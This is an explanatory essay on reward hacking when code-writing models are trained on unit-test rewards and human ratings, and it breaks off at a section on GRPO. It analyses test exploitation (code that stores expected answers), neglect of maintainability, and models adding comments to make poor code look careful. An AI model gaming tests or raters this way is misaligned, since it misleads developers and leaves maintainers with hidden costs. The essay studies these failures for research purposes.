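# Reward hacking through easily checked proxies: unit tests, maintainability and other qualities that are hard to judge

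## What tests check and what programmers want

Reward hacking is a failure of AI training in which a model scores well on the measure its developers reward without delivering what they wanted. The measure is a *proxy*, something countable that stands in for the *intended quality*. The intended quality is everything the people who commission the work want from it, whether or not anyone measures it. For language models that write code, the usual proxy is whether the code passes its tests. Programmers want that, but they also want code that a colleague can read now and change next year without breaking something else, and tests measure very little of this.

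### Tests and pass rates

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a given input and checks the result. For a function that adds up the prices in a shopping basket, one test might supply 2 and 3 and fail unless the answer is 5. Google's book on software engineering uses the term for tests of fairly narrow scope, such as a single class or method. Most are small, which makes them fast and deterministic (the same code gets the same result every time), so programmers can run them often as they work.

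A program's tests make up its test suite. The pass rate is the number of tests passed divided by the number run. ISO/IEC (2026), the international standards bodies, include this definition in a draft standard on measuring software quality.

A passing test is evidence about the inputs someone thought to try. A maker of hard drives can test one drive in a hundred and estimate the defect rate of the whole batch. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reading 3* explains that software can't be tested this way, because a program can work across a broad range of inputs and then fail abruptly at a single one.

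### What tests leave out

ISO/IEC 25010, the standard list of what people can want from software, divides product quality into nine characteristics in its current edition (ISO/IEC, 2023): functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Unit tests mostly check functional correctness, the part of functional suitability that means giving accurate results. Programmers can also write tests for speed and for some security holes. Hardly anyone writes a test for whether a function is easy to follow, and it is not obvious how such a test would work.

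People check for that by reading the code. In many projects a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer either accepts (merges) it or sends it back. freeCodeCamp's *What Google Taught Me About Code Reviews* lists questions that reviewers at Google ask, including whether the names are clear, whether the comments explain why something happens, and whether the code follows the house style. According to the copy of Google's review guide in miniasp's *What to look for in a code review*, programmers should keep a large reformatting separate from a change in function, because mixing them hides what changed and makes it harder to undo. Where the style guide only recommends something, new code can follow the recommendation or match the code around it, and Google's guide, in a copy that Advinans hosts, leaves that choice to judgement.

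Much of what these reviewers look for comes under maintainability: how easily people, or AI agents working on their own, can understand, change and extend code without breaking it. The formal definition in ISO/IEC 25010, which the software-architecture site arc42 reproduces, turns on whether the people meant to maintain a product can modify it "with effectiveness and efficiency". The standard divides maintainability into five parts:

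- modularity: a change to one component leaves the others alone
- reusability: the code can serve in more than one system
- analysability: a maintainer can find the cause of a fault, or work out what a change would affect
- modifiability: a maintainer can make the change without introducing defects
- testability: someone can design a feasible test of whether the code meets a requirement

The ISO/IEC draft proposes measures for all of these. Some need only the code. A static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it, can report how many modules follow the coding rules, or how many stay under a chosen limit of cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. The measures of modifiability depend on changes that people have already made. One compares the time that changes took with the expected time, and another counts the changes that maintainers finished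 on schedule without causing an incident. Neither can be calculated when a model has just written a function, because nobody has changed it yet.

### Two ways to price a parcel

O'Reilly's *What is maintainability?* asks readers to imagine two systems that compute the same output from the same input, one easy to modify and the other nearly impossible to understand. A small constructed example shows how that can happen. A delivery firm charges by the kilogram, at rates that depend on three regions and two weight classes, and rounds each price to the nearest cent. Version A of the pricing function keeps the rates in a table and applies one formula:

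```python
RATES = {("home", "light"): 3.50,     ("home", "heavy"): 3.00,
         ("nearby", "light"): 5.00,   ("nearby", "heavy"): 4.50,
         ("overseas", "light"): 9.00, ("overseas", "heavy"): 8.00}

def price(region, weight_class, kg):
    return round(RATES[region, weight_class] * kg, 2)
```

Version B has a branch for each combination, and each branch has its own copy of the calculation and the rounding:

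```python
def price(region, weight_class, kg):
    if region == "home" and weight_class == "light":
        return round(3.50 * kg, 2)
    if region == "home" and weight_class == "heavy":
        return round(3.00 * kg, 2)
    # four more branches of the same shape
```

The suite has six tests, one per combination. Each light parcel weighs 2 kg and each heavy one 10 kg, so the expected prices are 7, 30, 10, 45, 18 and 80 euros. Both versions pass all six tests.

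Now suppose the firm decides to round every price up to the next ten cents. In version A the programmer edits one line. In version B the programmer has to make the same edit six times and misses the last branch, which handles heavy parcels going overseas. All six tests still pass, because the test for that branch uses a price of 80 euros, which is the same under either rule. But a customer who sends 7.29 kg overseas pays 58.32 instead of 58.40. A careful programmer would add a test with a price that needs rounding. That one test would cover the new rule for every parcel in version A, but only for one branch in version B.

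A limit on code complexity might not have flagged version B. The simplest measure is one plus the number of if-statements, which gives version A a score of 1 and version B a score of 7, so a project with a limit of ten would accept both. The example also favours version A by design. If the firm had given each region its own pricing formula, version B's six branches might have been easier to start from. How maintainable code is depends partly on which change comes next, and nobody knows that when the code is written.

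### How ratings and tests become training

A language model first learns by predicting large amounts of text, including code. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a number (the reward), and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on human judgements. Raters score or compare a sample of the model's outputs, and developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a rater would prefer. The reward model then scores far more outputs than the raters could read. It cannot reliably learn from raters how to score qualities that they cannot judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends learned scorers for qualities that no program can check,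 such as whether a reply is helpful.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For code, the check runs unit tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example, a function that runs the tests on the model's code and returns 1.0 if they all pass. It returns 0.0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds. The function does not examine how the model wrote the code. Other developers give partial credit by using the fraction of tests passed as the reward.

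A common training method here, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to one task and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with scores above zero more likely and those with scores below zero less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight parcel functions and five pass, including versions A and B. With rewards of 1 and 0, each passing function scores about +0.77 and each failing one about −1.29. Versions A and B get the same score, so the reward doesn't favor the rate table.

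Developers still have good reasons to use tests. A test run costs almost nothing and gives the same score every time, and *What Broke & Why* notes that a program that runs tests cannot be swayed by flattery, as a learned scorer can. Tests can also score far more programs than people could review. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of unreliable test rewards, a fairly small model writes eight answers to each of 10,239 programming tasks, which makes 81,912 programs in one pass through the data. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 6,800 hours.

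Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than fifty papers on reinforcement learning for software. They recommend basing the reward on the results of running the code wherever tests exist, and keeping preference scores for secondary goals. They also acknowledge that a program can behave correctly and still be hard to understand, and that the aims of software work are hard to reduce to one number. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, object that the pass rate does not measure maintainability or security at all.

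### Cheating the tests and neglecting the rest

Code that earns the full reward can still fall short in different ways. A third version of the parcel function might contain only the six expected answers, returning 7.00 for a 2 kg parcel that stays in the home region, and so on. It would pass all six tests but could not price any other parcel. This is *test exploitation*, in which code passes the tests without doing the task. Version B prices every parcel correctly, but it shows *neglect of unmeasured quality*, in which code works but is poor in ways the reward does not measure. Both can happen without any intent on the model's part if the reward scores good and bad answers the same.

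Research on test rewards focuses mostly on exploitation and the related problem of wrong programs that pass weak test suites. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of training tasks, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A wrong program that passes a weak suite will pass it every time, so training can reward it repeatedly.

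Writing more tests is a fairly direct way to catch stored answers. MBPP, a well-known set of small Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and its extended version, MBPP+, adds roughly a hundred. Testing a hundred extra parcels would immediately expose the function with the six stored answers, but it would not distinguish version A from version B, which return the same price for every parcel.

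*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes code that passes the tests without being correct as the "only failure mode" of verifiable rewards. That is right if programmers want only correct output. If they also want maintainable code, there is at least one more failure mode, and it is harder to notice because the code works. The customer gets the right price and the developer sees every test pass. Whoever has to change the function later, perhaps months afterwards, has more work to do and may never connect it with the way a model was trained.

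### A gap and its cause

Even if code that passes its tests is often poor in other respects, that does not show that training on tests made it poor.

The gap is well documented. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies by a single author, collects examples of it as background. In one, Liu and colleagues ran static analysers on 4,066 programs by ChatGPT and found style or maintainability problems in 1,930. In another, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub's coding assistant Copilot tasks that invited well-known security mistakes, and about 40 per cent of its 1,689 programs were vulnerable. (Maintainers' own verdicts on code that passed are a separate and more telling body of evidence.)

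But the Copilot result dates from 2021. The model behind Copilot had learned by predicting text and public code, before rewards based on tests became common, so those rewards can't be the whole explanation, at least for security. Models imitate the code they learn from, and much public code is untidy, including code that people wrote in a hurry. A user who asks for a working function also may not mention that someone will have to maintain it.

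Training may still preserve such faults, or add to them. Kadam names two mechanisms that could make code needlessly long. In RLHF, researchers have traced much of the gain in reward to longer answers. In RLVR, the original form of GRPO has a bias that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. He calls both mechanisms plausible but says that neither has been studied directly for its effect on code quality.

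To test whether training on test results alone makes a model write worse code, researchers would have to train a model that way and compare the quality of its code before and after. Ideally, they would also compare it with a second copy of the starting model, trained on the same tasks with a different reward. Robeyns and Aitchison trained models with and without a quality score in the reward, and reviewers who did not know which model had written the code preferred the code from the model trained with the score. So a reward can improve code quality, but this comparison does not show whether a reward made only of tests lowers it, because a model trained without the score could write worse code than the other model without writing worse code than it did before training.

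## How limits on what raters can judge enter the reward

Human raters can notice things that tests don't check. Most programmers who saw the two parcel functions side by side would probably prefer the one with the rate table, so a reward based on human judgement could favour maintainable code. How much it does depends on what raters notice and how developers turn the raters' choices into numbers.

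### From choices to scores

Raters usually compare two answers and pick one. They could score each answer instead, but scoring takes more mental effort and people calibrate their scores poorly, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

The standard way to turn choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. Each answer has a score r, and the scores determine how likely a rater is to prefer answer A to answer B:

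$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it.

The reward model that produces these scores is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Developers run it on both answers in a pair and calculate a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. They then adjust the model to reduce the loss, and repeat this over the whole set of comparisons.

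If the two parcel functions start with equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If a rater picks version A and the adjustment gives it a lead of 2, the loss on that choice falls to 0.13, but the loss on a later rater's choice of version B would be 2.13. If three raters in four pick version A, the average loss is lowest at a lead of about 1.1, where the formula gives a 75 per cent chance that a rater picks version A.

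If the raters split evenly between two programs, the reward model fits their choices best by giving both programs the same score. It gets the same data whether the raters thought the programs equally maintainable or had no idea and guessed.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters prefer one option to another. Casper and colleagues imagine an action A that raters always value at 1, and an action B that they value at 10 in 40 per cent of cases and at 0 in the rest, because they overlook its benefits. Raters prefer A 60 per cent of the time, so the fitted score puts A ahead by about 0.4, even though they value B at 4 on average and A at only 1. In code, A might be a clear error message that everybody notices, and B a structure that will save someone a week of work next year.

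### A rater with a poor view of maintainability

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a rater's uncertainty can change how much each quality counts toward the reward. Each program has a correctness c and a maintainability m, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The developers care about both equally, so the intended quality is c + m. A rater sees correctness exactly but gets only a noisy reading of maintainability, s = m + noise, where the noise has a variance of 9. The typical error in that reading is three times as large as the typical difference between a program's maintainability and the average.

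A sensible rater does not put much trust in such a reading. The best estimate of m shrinks the reading in proportion to how much of its variation is real:

$$E[m \mid s] = \frac{1}{1 + 9}\, s = \frac{s}{10}$$

This rater judges programs by c + s/10. Over many comparisons the noise averages out, and the reward model learns a reward proportional to c + m/10, which weights correctness ten times as heavily as maintainability. A change that adds one unit of correctness raises this reward if it lowers maintainability by less than ten units, but the developers would have refused the change if it lowered maintainability by more than one.

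A rater may instead take the reading at face value and judge by c + s. The noise still averages out, and the learned reward keeps the ratio at one to one, but the data are much noisier. If two programs are equally maintainable and one is a unit better on correctness, a rater who discounts the reading picks the better program 99 per cent of the time, while a rater who trusts it does so only 59 per cent of the time. A majority vote would need about 75 trusting raters to make that choice correctly 95 per cent of the time.

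So noise in the ratings does not skew the reward by itself, as long as the errors even out. Discounting the unclear quality does, and ignoring it altogether takes its weight to zero. (Overlooking, as in Casper and colleagues' example, is an error that always runs in one direction, so averaging does not remove it.)

A rater is right to discount maintainability. Across random pairs of programs, the discounting rater picks the one with the higher intended quality 77 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the trusting rater. Two discounting raters also agree with each other in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for two trusting raters. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgements. In this example, selecting raters this way would favour those who discount. Asking similar raters to check the finished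 model would not reveal the problem, because they would discount maintainability again.

### Comments as a stand-in

Raters can also guess at maintainability from a surface cue, an easily seen feature such as the number of comments. Suppose the number of comments is measured on the same scale as the other two qualities, is unrelated to correctness, and has a correlation of 0.5 with maintainability in the programs that raters see. Comments then account for 25 per cent of the variation in maintainability, while the rater's own noisy reading accounts for 10 per cent, so a sensible rater will use both but give more weight to the comments. If k stands for comments and s for the noisy reading, the best estimate of maintainability is (6k + s)/13, and the reward model learns to give comments six times as much weight as maintainability itself. Somebody could then get a higher reward by adding comments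 to version B of the parcel function without changing any of its six branches.

| Basis of the reward | Weight on correctness | Weight on maintainability | Weight on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who discounts the noisy reading | 1 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Rater who takes the reading at face value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater who also goes by comments | 1 | 1/13 | 6/13 |
| Unit tests | 1, where the tests reach | 0 | 0 |

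A reward based only on unit tests gives maintainability zero weight, however often the tests are run. With a weight of even a tenth, the more maintainable of two equally correct programs would receive a higher reward on average.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe human ratings, AI ratings and automatic checks as lossy compressions of what people want, which give the same score to different behaviours. They argue that the source of the reward is not the core problem. For maintainability the source does matter, because a rater may notice a little of it, while tests don't measure it at all. Their main concern about automatic checks is how a model reaches an answer, for instance by guessing and then inventing the reasoning, whereas badly structured code is a fault in the product the user receives.

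Wang and colleagues call surface cues "survivor features" because they remain after a reward model compresses many criteria into one score. Their examples are mostly about prose, such as length and a deferential style. For code, the cue can be part of the raters' instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons, asked its code raters to assess whether an answer had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established coding styles. This is reasonable, since good comments help, but it directs every rater's attention to the same visible feature. In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the framing of such instructions affects the result.

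Left to themselves, programmers disagree about comments. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experts pairs of short Python programs that solved the same problem, and told them how the two differed. Each pair got three ratings on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other. When the programs differed in the amount of commenting, two experts' ratings were 1.93 points apart on average, compared with 1.94 for ratings chosen at random. The experts disagreed least about readability, at 1.49 points. If raters simply followed their own taste, many of their votes on comments would cancel out, and comments would get a large weight in the reward mainly where instructions or a shared belief pushed raters the same way.

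Comments can also mislead an automated scorer. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on code without comments to choose the better of two programs. Putting the comments back for the test lowered accuracy at picking the correct program from 63.0 to 59.1 per cent in one model and from 59.5 to 53.3 per cent in another. They suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code seem better. However, these models learned from machine-made comparisons, so the result is weak evidence of how easily comments mislead human raters.

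Well-commented code does not always have a simple structure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five AI coding agents and from people. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had the highest median share of comment lines, at 7.6 per cent, while the median human change had none. Claude Code also produced the most deeply nested code, with a median of four levels compared with three for the others. Its pull requests were much larger, which may explain some of the nesting. The comparison does not show whether training caused any of these patterns.

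### Why maintainability is hard to rate

The most obvious difficulty in judging maintainability is that its effects come later, when somebody changes the code. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of software metrics, suggests that the failure rate of later changes and the time it takes to modify code after a fault may capture maintenance cost better than structural measures do, but raters see the code too early to observe either. According to the review, cyclomatic complexity is not a validated measure of maintainability, so developers cannot simply use it to check their raters' judgments.

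Maintainability also depends on code that the rater may never see. A neat new function makes a project harder to maintain if the project already has one that does the same job. Maintenance effort grows with the size of the whole code base, even when the added code is easy to understand. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with programmers, the two participants who added the most code with AI help on the first task also scored highest on a measure of how understandable the code was. Someone comparing two short extracts cannot take the size of the code base into account.

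Raters are also limited by time and skill. Liu and colleagues asked 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years' programming experience, to choose between pairs of programs. Each choice took a developer 7.8 minutes on average, with 6.8 minutes for correctness and about 9 for speed or security. When three developers judged each pair, the majority picked the correct program 84.9 per cent of the time, the faster one 74.9 per cent of the time, and the more secure one only 59.7 per cent of the time.

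Liu and colleagues counted every tie as half right in that last figure. The developers called 73.9 per cent of the security pairs equally secure, although a static analyser had found a vulnerability in one program of each pair. Without the ties, the developers' accuracy was about 87 per cent, so they were usually right when they saw a difference, but most of the time they saw none. None of them reported low confidence, which suggests that they missed the vulnerabilities rather than noticing and discounting them. Several language models picked the secure program in more than 95 per cent of pairs, so the code did contain evidence of the difference. Like maintainability, security is a quality that a program can lack while its output looks fine.

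More recent projects have asked for similar experience. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required its code raters to have worked in software engineering and collected three to five independent judgements for each comparison. Lambert reports that developers have to book coding raters weeks in advance, and describes a contract of about half a million dollars that delivers data weekly over six weeks. Developers can expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality.

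Careful checking can take much longer than Liu and colleagues' raters spent. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a test of coding agents, three full-time professionals checked an AI judge's verdicts on the agents' work. They reviewed about one task an hour, even though they had the original problem report, a reference solution and the logs from running the code. They were validating a benchmark, not supplying training data, and mostly checked whether the code worked.

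In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), three graduate annotators agreed only weakly when they scored the design of 200 whole AI-written code repositories from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores have almost nothing in common, was 0.37 for how they ranked the repositories and 0.22 for their actual scores. The higher figure is probably the fairer one for RLHF, because comparing programs in pairs removes differences in how strictly people mark. But the annotators agreed even less on the rankings for the other two qualities they scored, similarity of meaning and of programming interface, so design was not unusually hard for them to judge.

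In the calculation above, this correlation equals the weight a sensible rater gives to the noisy reading, which was 0.1. A value of 0.37 would make correctness count 2.7 times as much as maintainability instead of ten times. That may be too optimistic, because raters who all rely on the same surface cue will also agree with each other.

*Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found better agreement on a smaller task. Nine developers each reviewed 20 code samples, in their original form and in versions that language models had reorganised. They rated statements such as "I feel comfortable adding new features into this code", and their ratings mostly had a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Evidently, people can agree on how maintainable a short piece of code seems. But the developers did not add any features, so the study did not test whether their ratings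 were right.

### What better rating could fix

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which improvements to RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp, and maintainability poses problems of both kinds.

Casper and colleagues count mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable. Raters often earn a fee per example, which gives them a reason to hurry, and developers could pay them for their time instead. But more time only helps raters catch errors that they are able to find by looking. In one study they cite, people checking text summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

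They also consider missing information tractable. In their example, raters saw only flat images of a robot hand, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object because from that angle it appeared to be grasping the object. The remedy is to show raters everything the model can observe. For code, this would mean giving them the whole repository, which might let them catch a duplicated function. But maintainability also depends on the next change to the code, which neither the raters nor the model can observe, so that part of it does not fit the tractable category.

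Casper and colleagues list tasks that are too difficult for people to evaluate among the fundamental problems, mainly with models that outperform their raters in mind. Version B of the parcel function is a much simpler case. Any programmer can understand it and still not know which change the firm will want next. Casper and colleagues also list as fundamental the problem that models can mislead raters, because training rewards whatever raters approve of. For example, a model could add comments that make poor code look carefully written. Better instructions could reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

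Developers could still learn about the next change by waiting for it, or by paying programmers to make one and using the time they took as the rating. This would still count as RLHF, because people would supply the feedback. But better feedback would cost more, a trade-off that Casper and colleagues also class as fundamental. Liu and colleagues put the cost of one comparison at about six dollars, with three people paid California's minimum wage to read short programs. Modifying both programs in a pair could take a skilled programmer hours, and the rating would cover only the one change the developers thought to request.

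## What optimisation does to the qualities a reward leaves out

Training on a reward that gives maintainability little or no weight might make code worse, leave it as it was, or even improve it by accident. The usual argument that it makes code worse comes from economics, where employers have a similar problem because they can only pay staff for what they can measure.

### Teaching to the test

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. Paying for a measured task makes the worker put more effort into it, but can draw effort away from the others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the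 basic skills that the tests measured, and preferred a fixed salary.

The opponents can be right, depending on how the two kinds of teaching affect each other. If the measurement is exact, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2 \cdot \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much the worker's cost of an extra unit of unmeasured effort rises with measured effort, and C₂₂ is how much it rises with unmeasured effort. Each extra unit of measured effort therefore displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort. So the employer should pay what the measured work is worth, minus the value of the work it displaces.

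Suppose an hour of either kind of teaching is worth 1. If an extra hour of drilling displaces half an hour of creative teaching, the best rate is 0.5. If drilling and creative teaching don't affect each other, the best rate is 1. If an extra hour of drilling makes creative teaching easier, so that teachers do half an hour more of it, the best rate is 1.5. Economists call two tasks substitutes when doing more of one displaces the other, and complements when it makes the other easier. The formula also assumes that teachers do some creative teaching without extra pay.

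In a more extreme case, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure the builder's punctuality but not the builder's care. The builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and can divide that effort between the two in any way. The job is worth nothing without some care. Any bonus for punctuality makes the builder put all their effort into punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus.

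Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to the statewide test. Giving out answers is like exploiting the tests in code, while dropping creative writing to make time for drills is like neglecting qualities that aren't measured.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the argument to AI by comparing a reward to a contract that cannot list everything the parties want. Developers can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is harder to reward it for accommodating other drivers. A weaker reward for arriving quickly might then produce better driving, and sometimes developers might do best to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. For code, this would mean giving less weight to test results.

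Unlike a teacher on a fixed salary, who still teaches, a model that receives no reward learns nothing from reinforcement learning. It keeps writing code the way it learned to from text and gets no better at passing tests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people also use shared norms to fill gaps in a contract. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. A model may have picked up similar norms about code from the text it learned from, but a reward for passing tests doesn't reinforce them.

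### A shared resource

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove more general results about incomplete goals. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and a person's utility U(s) rises with every one of them. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute, so each attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute i cannot fall below a minimum bᵢ. The person gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the system raises the proxy as far as possible.

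Theorem 1 states that if the system settles at a state s*, every attribute k that the proxy omits ends at its floor:

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

The system would not settle while an omitted attribute was above its floor, because it could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one, and get a higher proxy score.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

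Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with floors at 0, and the system raises the first two attributes evenly and lowers the other two evenly. These starting values are invented, but they fit the example, where diversity and well-being start high.

| State | Proxy (first two) | Utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers: (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
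| Later: (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| End: (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy is useful at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and the site has plenty of the other two qualities. Utility reaches its highest possible value, 20, when the proxy is at 10. It then falls, but drops below its starting level only during the last 1 per cent or so of the proxy's rise. Developers cannot tell from the proxy alone that they should stop at 10.

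The outcome also depends on where the site starts. If it started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with most of the resource unused, reaching the same final state would raise utility from 4 to 14.1. This may be closer to the case of a model that passes few tests before training. If the designers could reward three attributes, the site would end with a utility of 17.3, which is below the best possible result but better than the original starting point.

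Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which a loss is certain and can be as large as one likes. In symbols, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact (closed and bounded) for every level of utility u. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The theorem states that this holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy that is continuous and rises with each of its attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that a floor bₖ below B guarantees that full optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower.

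The loss depends heavily on the floor, the lowest value an unrewarded attribute can take. Suppose two attributes x and y have a total utility of x + y, are limited by eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and start at (0, 0). Optimising a proxy that rewards only x can raise x to at most 0.69, and each equal step towards that maximum requires a larger drop in y. Utility ends at −9.3 if the floor for y is −10, and at −99.3 if it is −100. In the website example the floors are at 0, so the loss is small.

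The quality of a single function probably can't fall very far either, since a programmer who finds it hopeless can throw it away and write a new one. The damage is limited to the work of rewriting it. That limit is much higher in a large code base, where many parts depend on each other.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain. But from (1, 1, 7, 7), the first two attributes cannot both rise unless the others fall, so utility would stay at 16. The other is to revise the proxy as conditions change, always rewarding the attributes that add the most utility for the resource they use. At the start these are revenue and engagement, and at (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equal, so the designers would know to stop. Somebody would have to know how much the omitted attributes are currently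 worth, and raters find this hard to judge for maintainability.

### Dividing a fixed effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to trained models. A model has a budget B of effort, such as computation, to divide among N qualities, of which the reward measures only K. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The developers value quality i at wᵢ and the reward weights it at rᵢ. The model behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these weights:

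$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if the reward measures quality } i \\ (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the developers' own goals, which the model may have learned in other ways. Under Proposition 1, the model never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the developers would want, and it puts in less whenever the actual and ideal divisions of effort both give some to every quality. The total value is always lower than it could be.

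Suppose the developers give correctness and maintainability a weight of 1 each, and the reward measures only correctness, also with a weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, e₁ for correctness and e₂ for maintainability. Total effort is 100 and λ is 0.8. The model's weights are then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for correctness and 0.2 for maintainability, so it maximises √e₁ + 0.2√e₂. At the maximum, an extra unit of effort adds the same amount to either term, which happens when e₂ is 4 per cent of e₁.

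| Reward weight on correctness | Effort split | Correctness | Maintainability | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 to 4 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.25 | 80 to 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 0 | 50 to 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

Cutting the reward's weight on correctness to 0.25 lowers correctness somewhat but more than doubles maintainability, the effect Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. If the reward kept its full weight on correctness and gave maintainability a weight of a tenth, as the discounting rater's judgements would, the split between correctness and maintainability would be about 93 to 7.

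The last row of the table implies that developers should not reward correctness at all, which is a weakness of the model. The result follows from assuming that total effort is always 100 and that, without a reward, it is divided perfectly. With a fixed total, weaker incentives can't reduce effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version, workers can also work less, and a language model that gets a weaker signal from tests may learn less from them. If reducing the weight to 0.25 also cut total effort from 100 to below about 77, the developers would be worse off than with the full weight.

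One of Wang and Huang's corollaries is also wrong as stated. They claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is lower than its value to the developers. In the second row, correctness has a weight of 0.25 and a value of 1, but it gets 80 units of effort when the ideal is 50. A quality's weight matters only relative to the weights on the other qualities. Proposition 1 doesn't depend on this corollary.

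Changing a weight also has no effect on faults that the measure cannot detect. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models a reward that can depend only on coarse features of an output, each combining several of its characteristics. In this model, no reward that rises with those features can elicit some of the outputs the AI could produce. For example, if storing likely answers raised the pass rate more per unit of effort than writing general logic did, a reward for passing would favour stored answers whether it was strong or weak. Developers would need a different measure, such as tests with new inputs.

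Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI agents get more tools. They assume that each tool, and each pair of tools that interact, adds a quality to check. If all pairs interact, ten tools give at least 55 qualities and twenty give at least 210. Evaluation budgets grow more slowly, so the share of qualities the reward covers falls towards zero. But this counts every quality equally, and a small share of them could account for most of the value. An end-to-end test can also catch a fault in any interaction it exercises. Wang and Huang reply that one score gives the model only one dimension of feedback. This makes it harder for the model to learn what went wrong, but the score can still discourage many kinds of fault.

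### What GRPO reinforces

A language model in training writes answers, and the training method makes some of them more likely. The model does not obviously divide up a budget of effort. The effect of a test reward is directly visible in GRPO, which compares answers to the same task.

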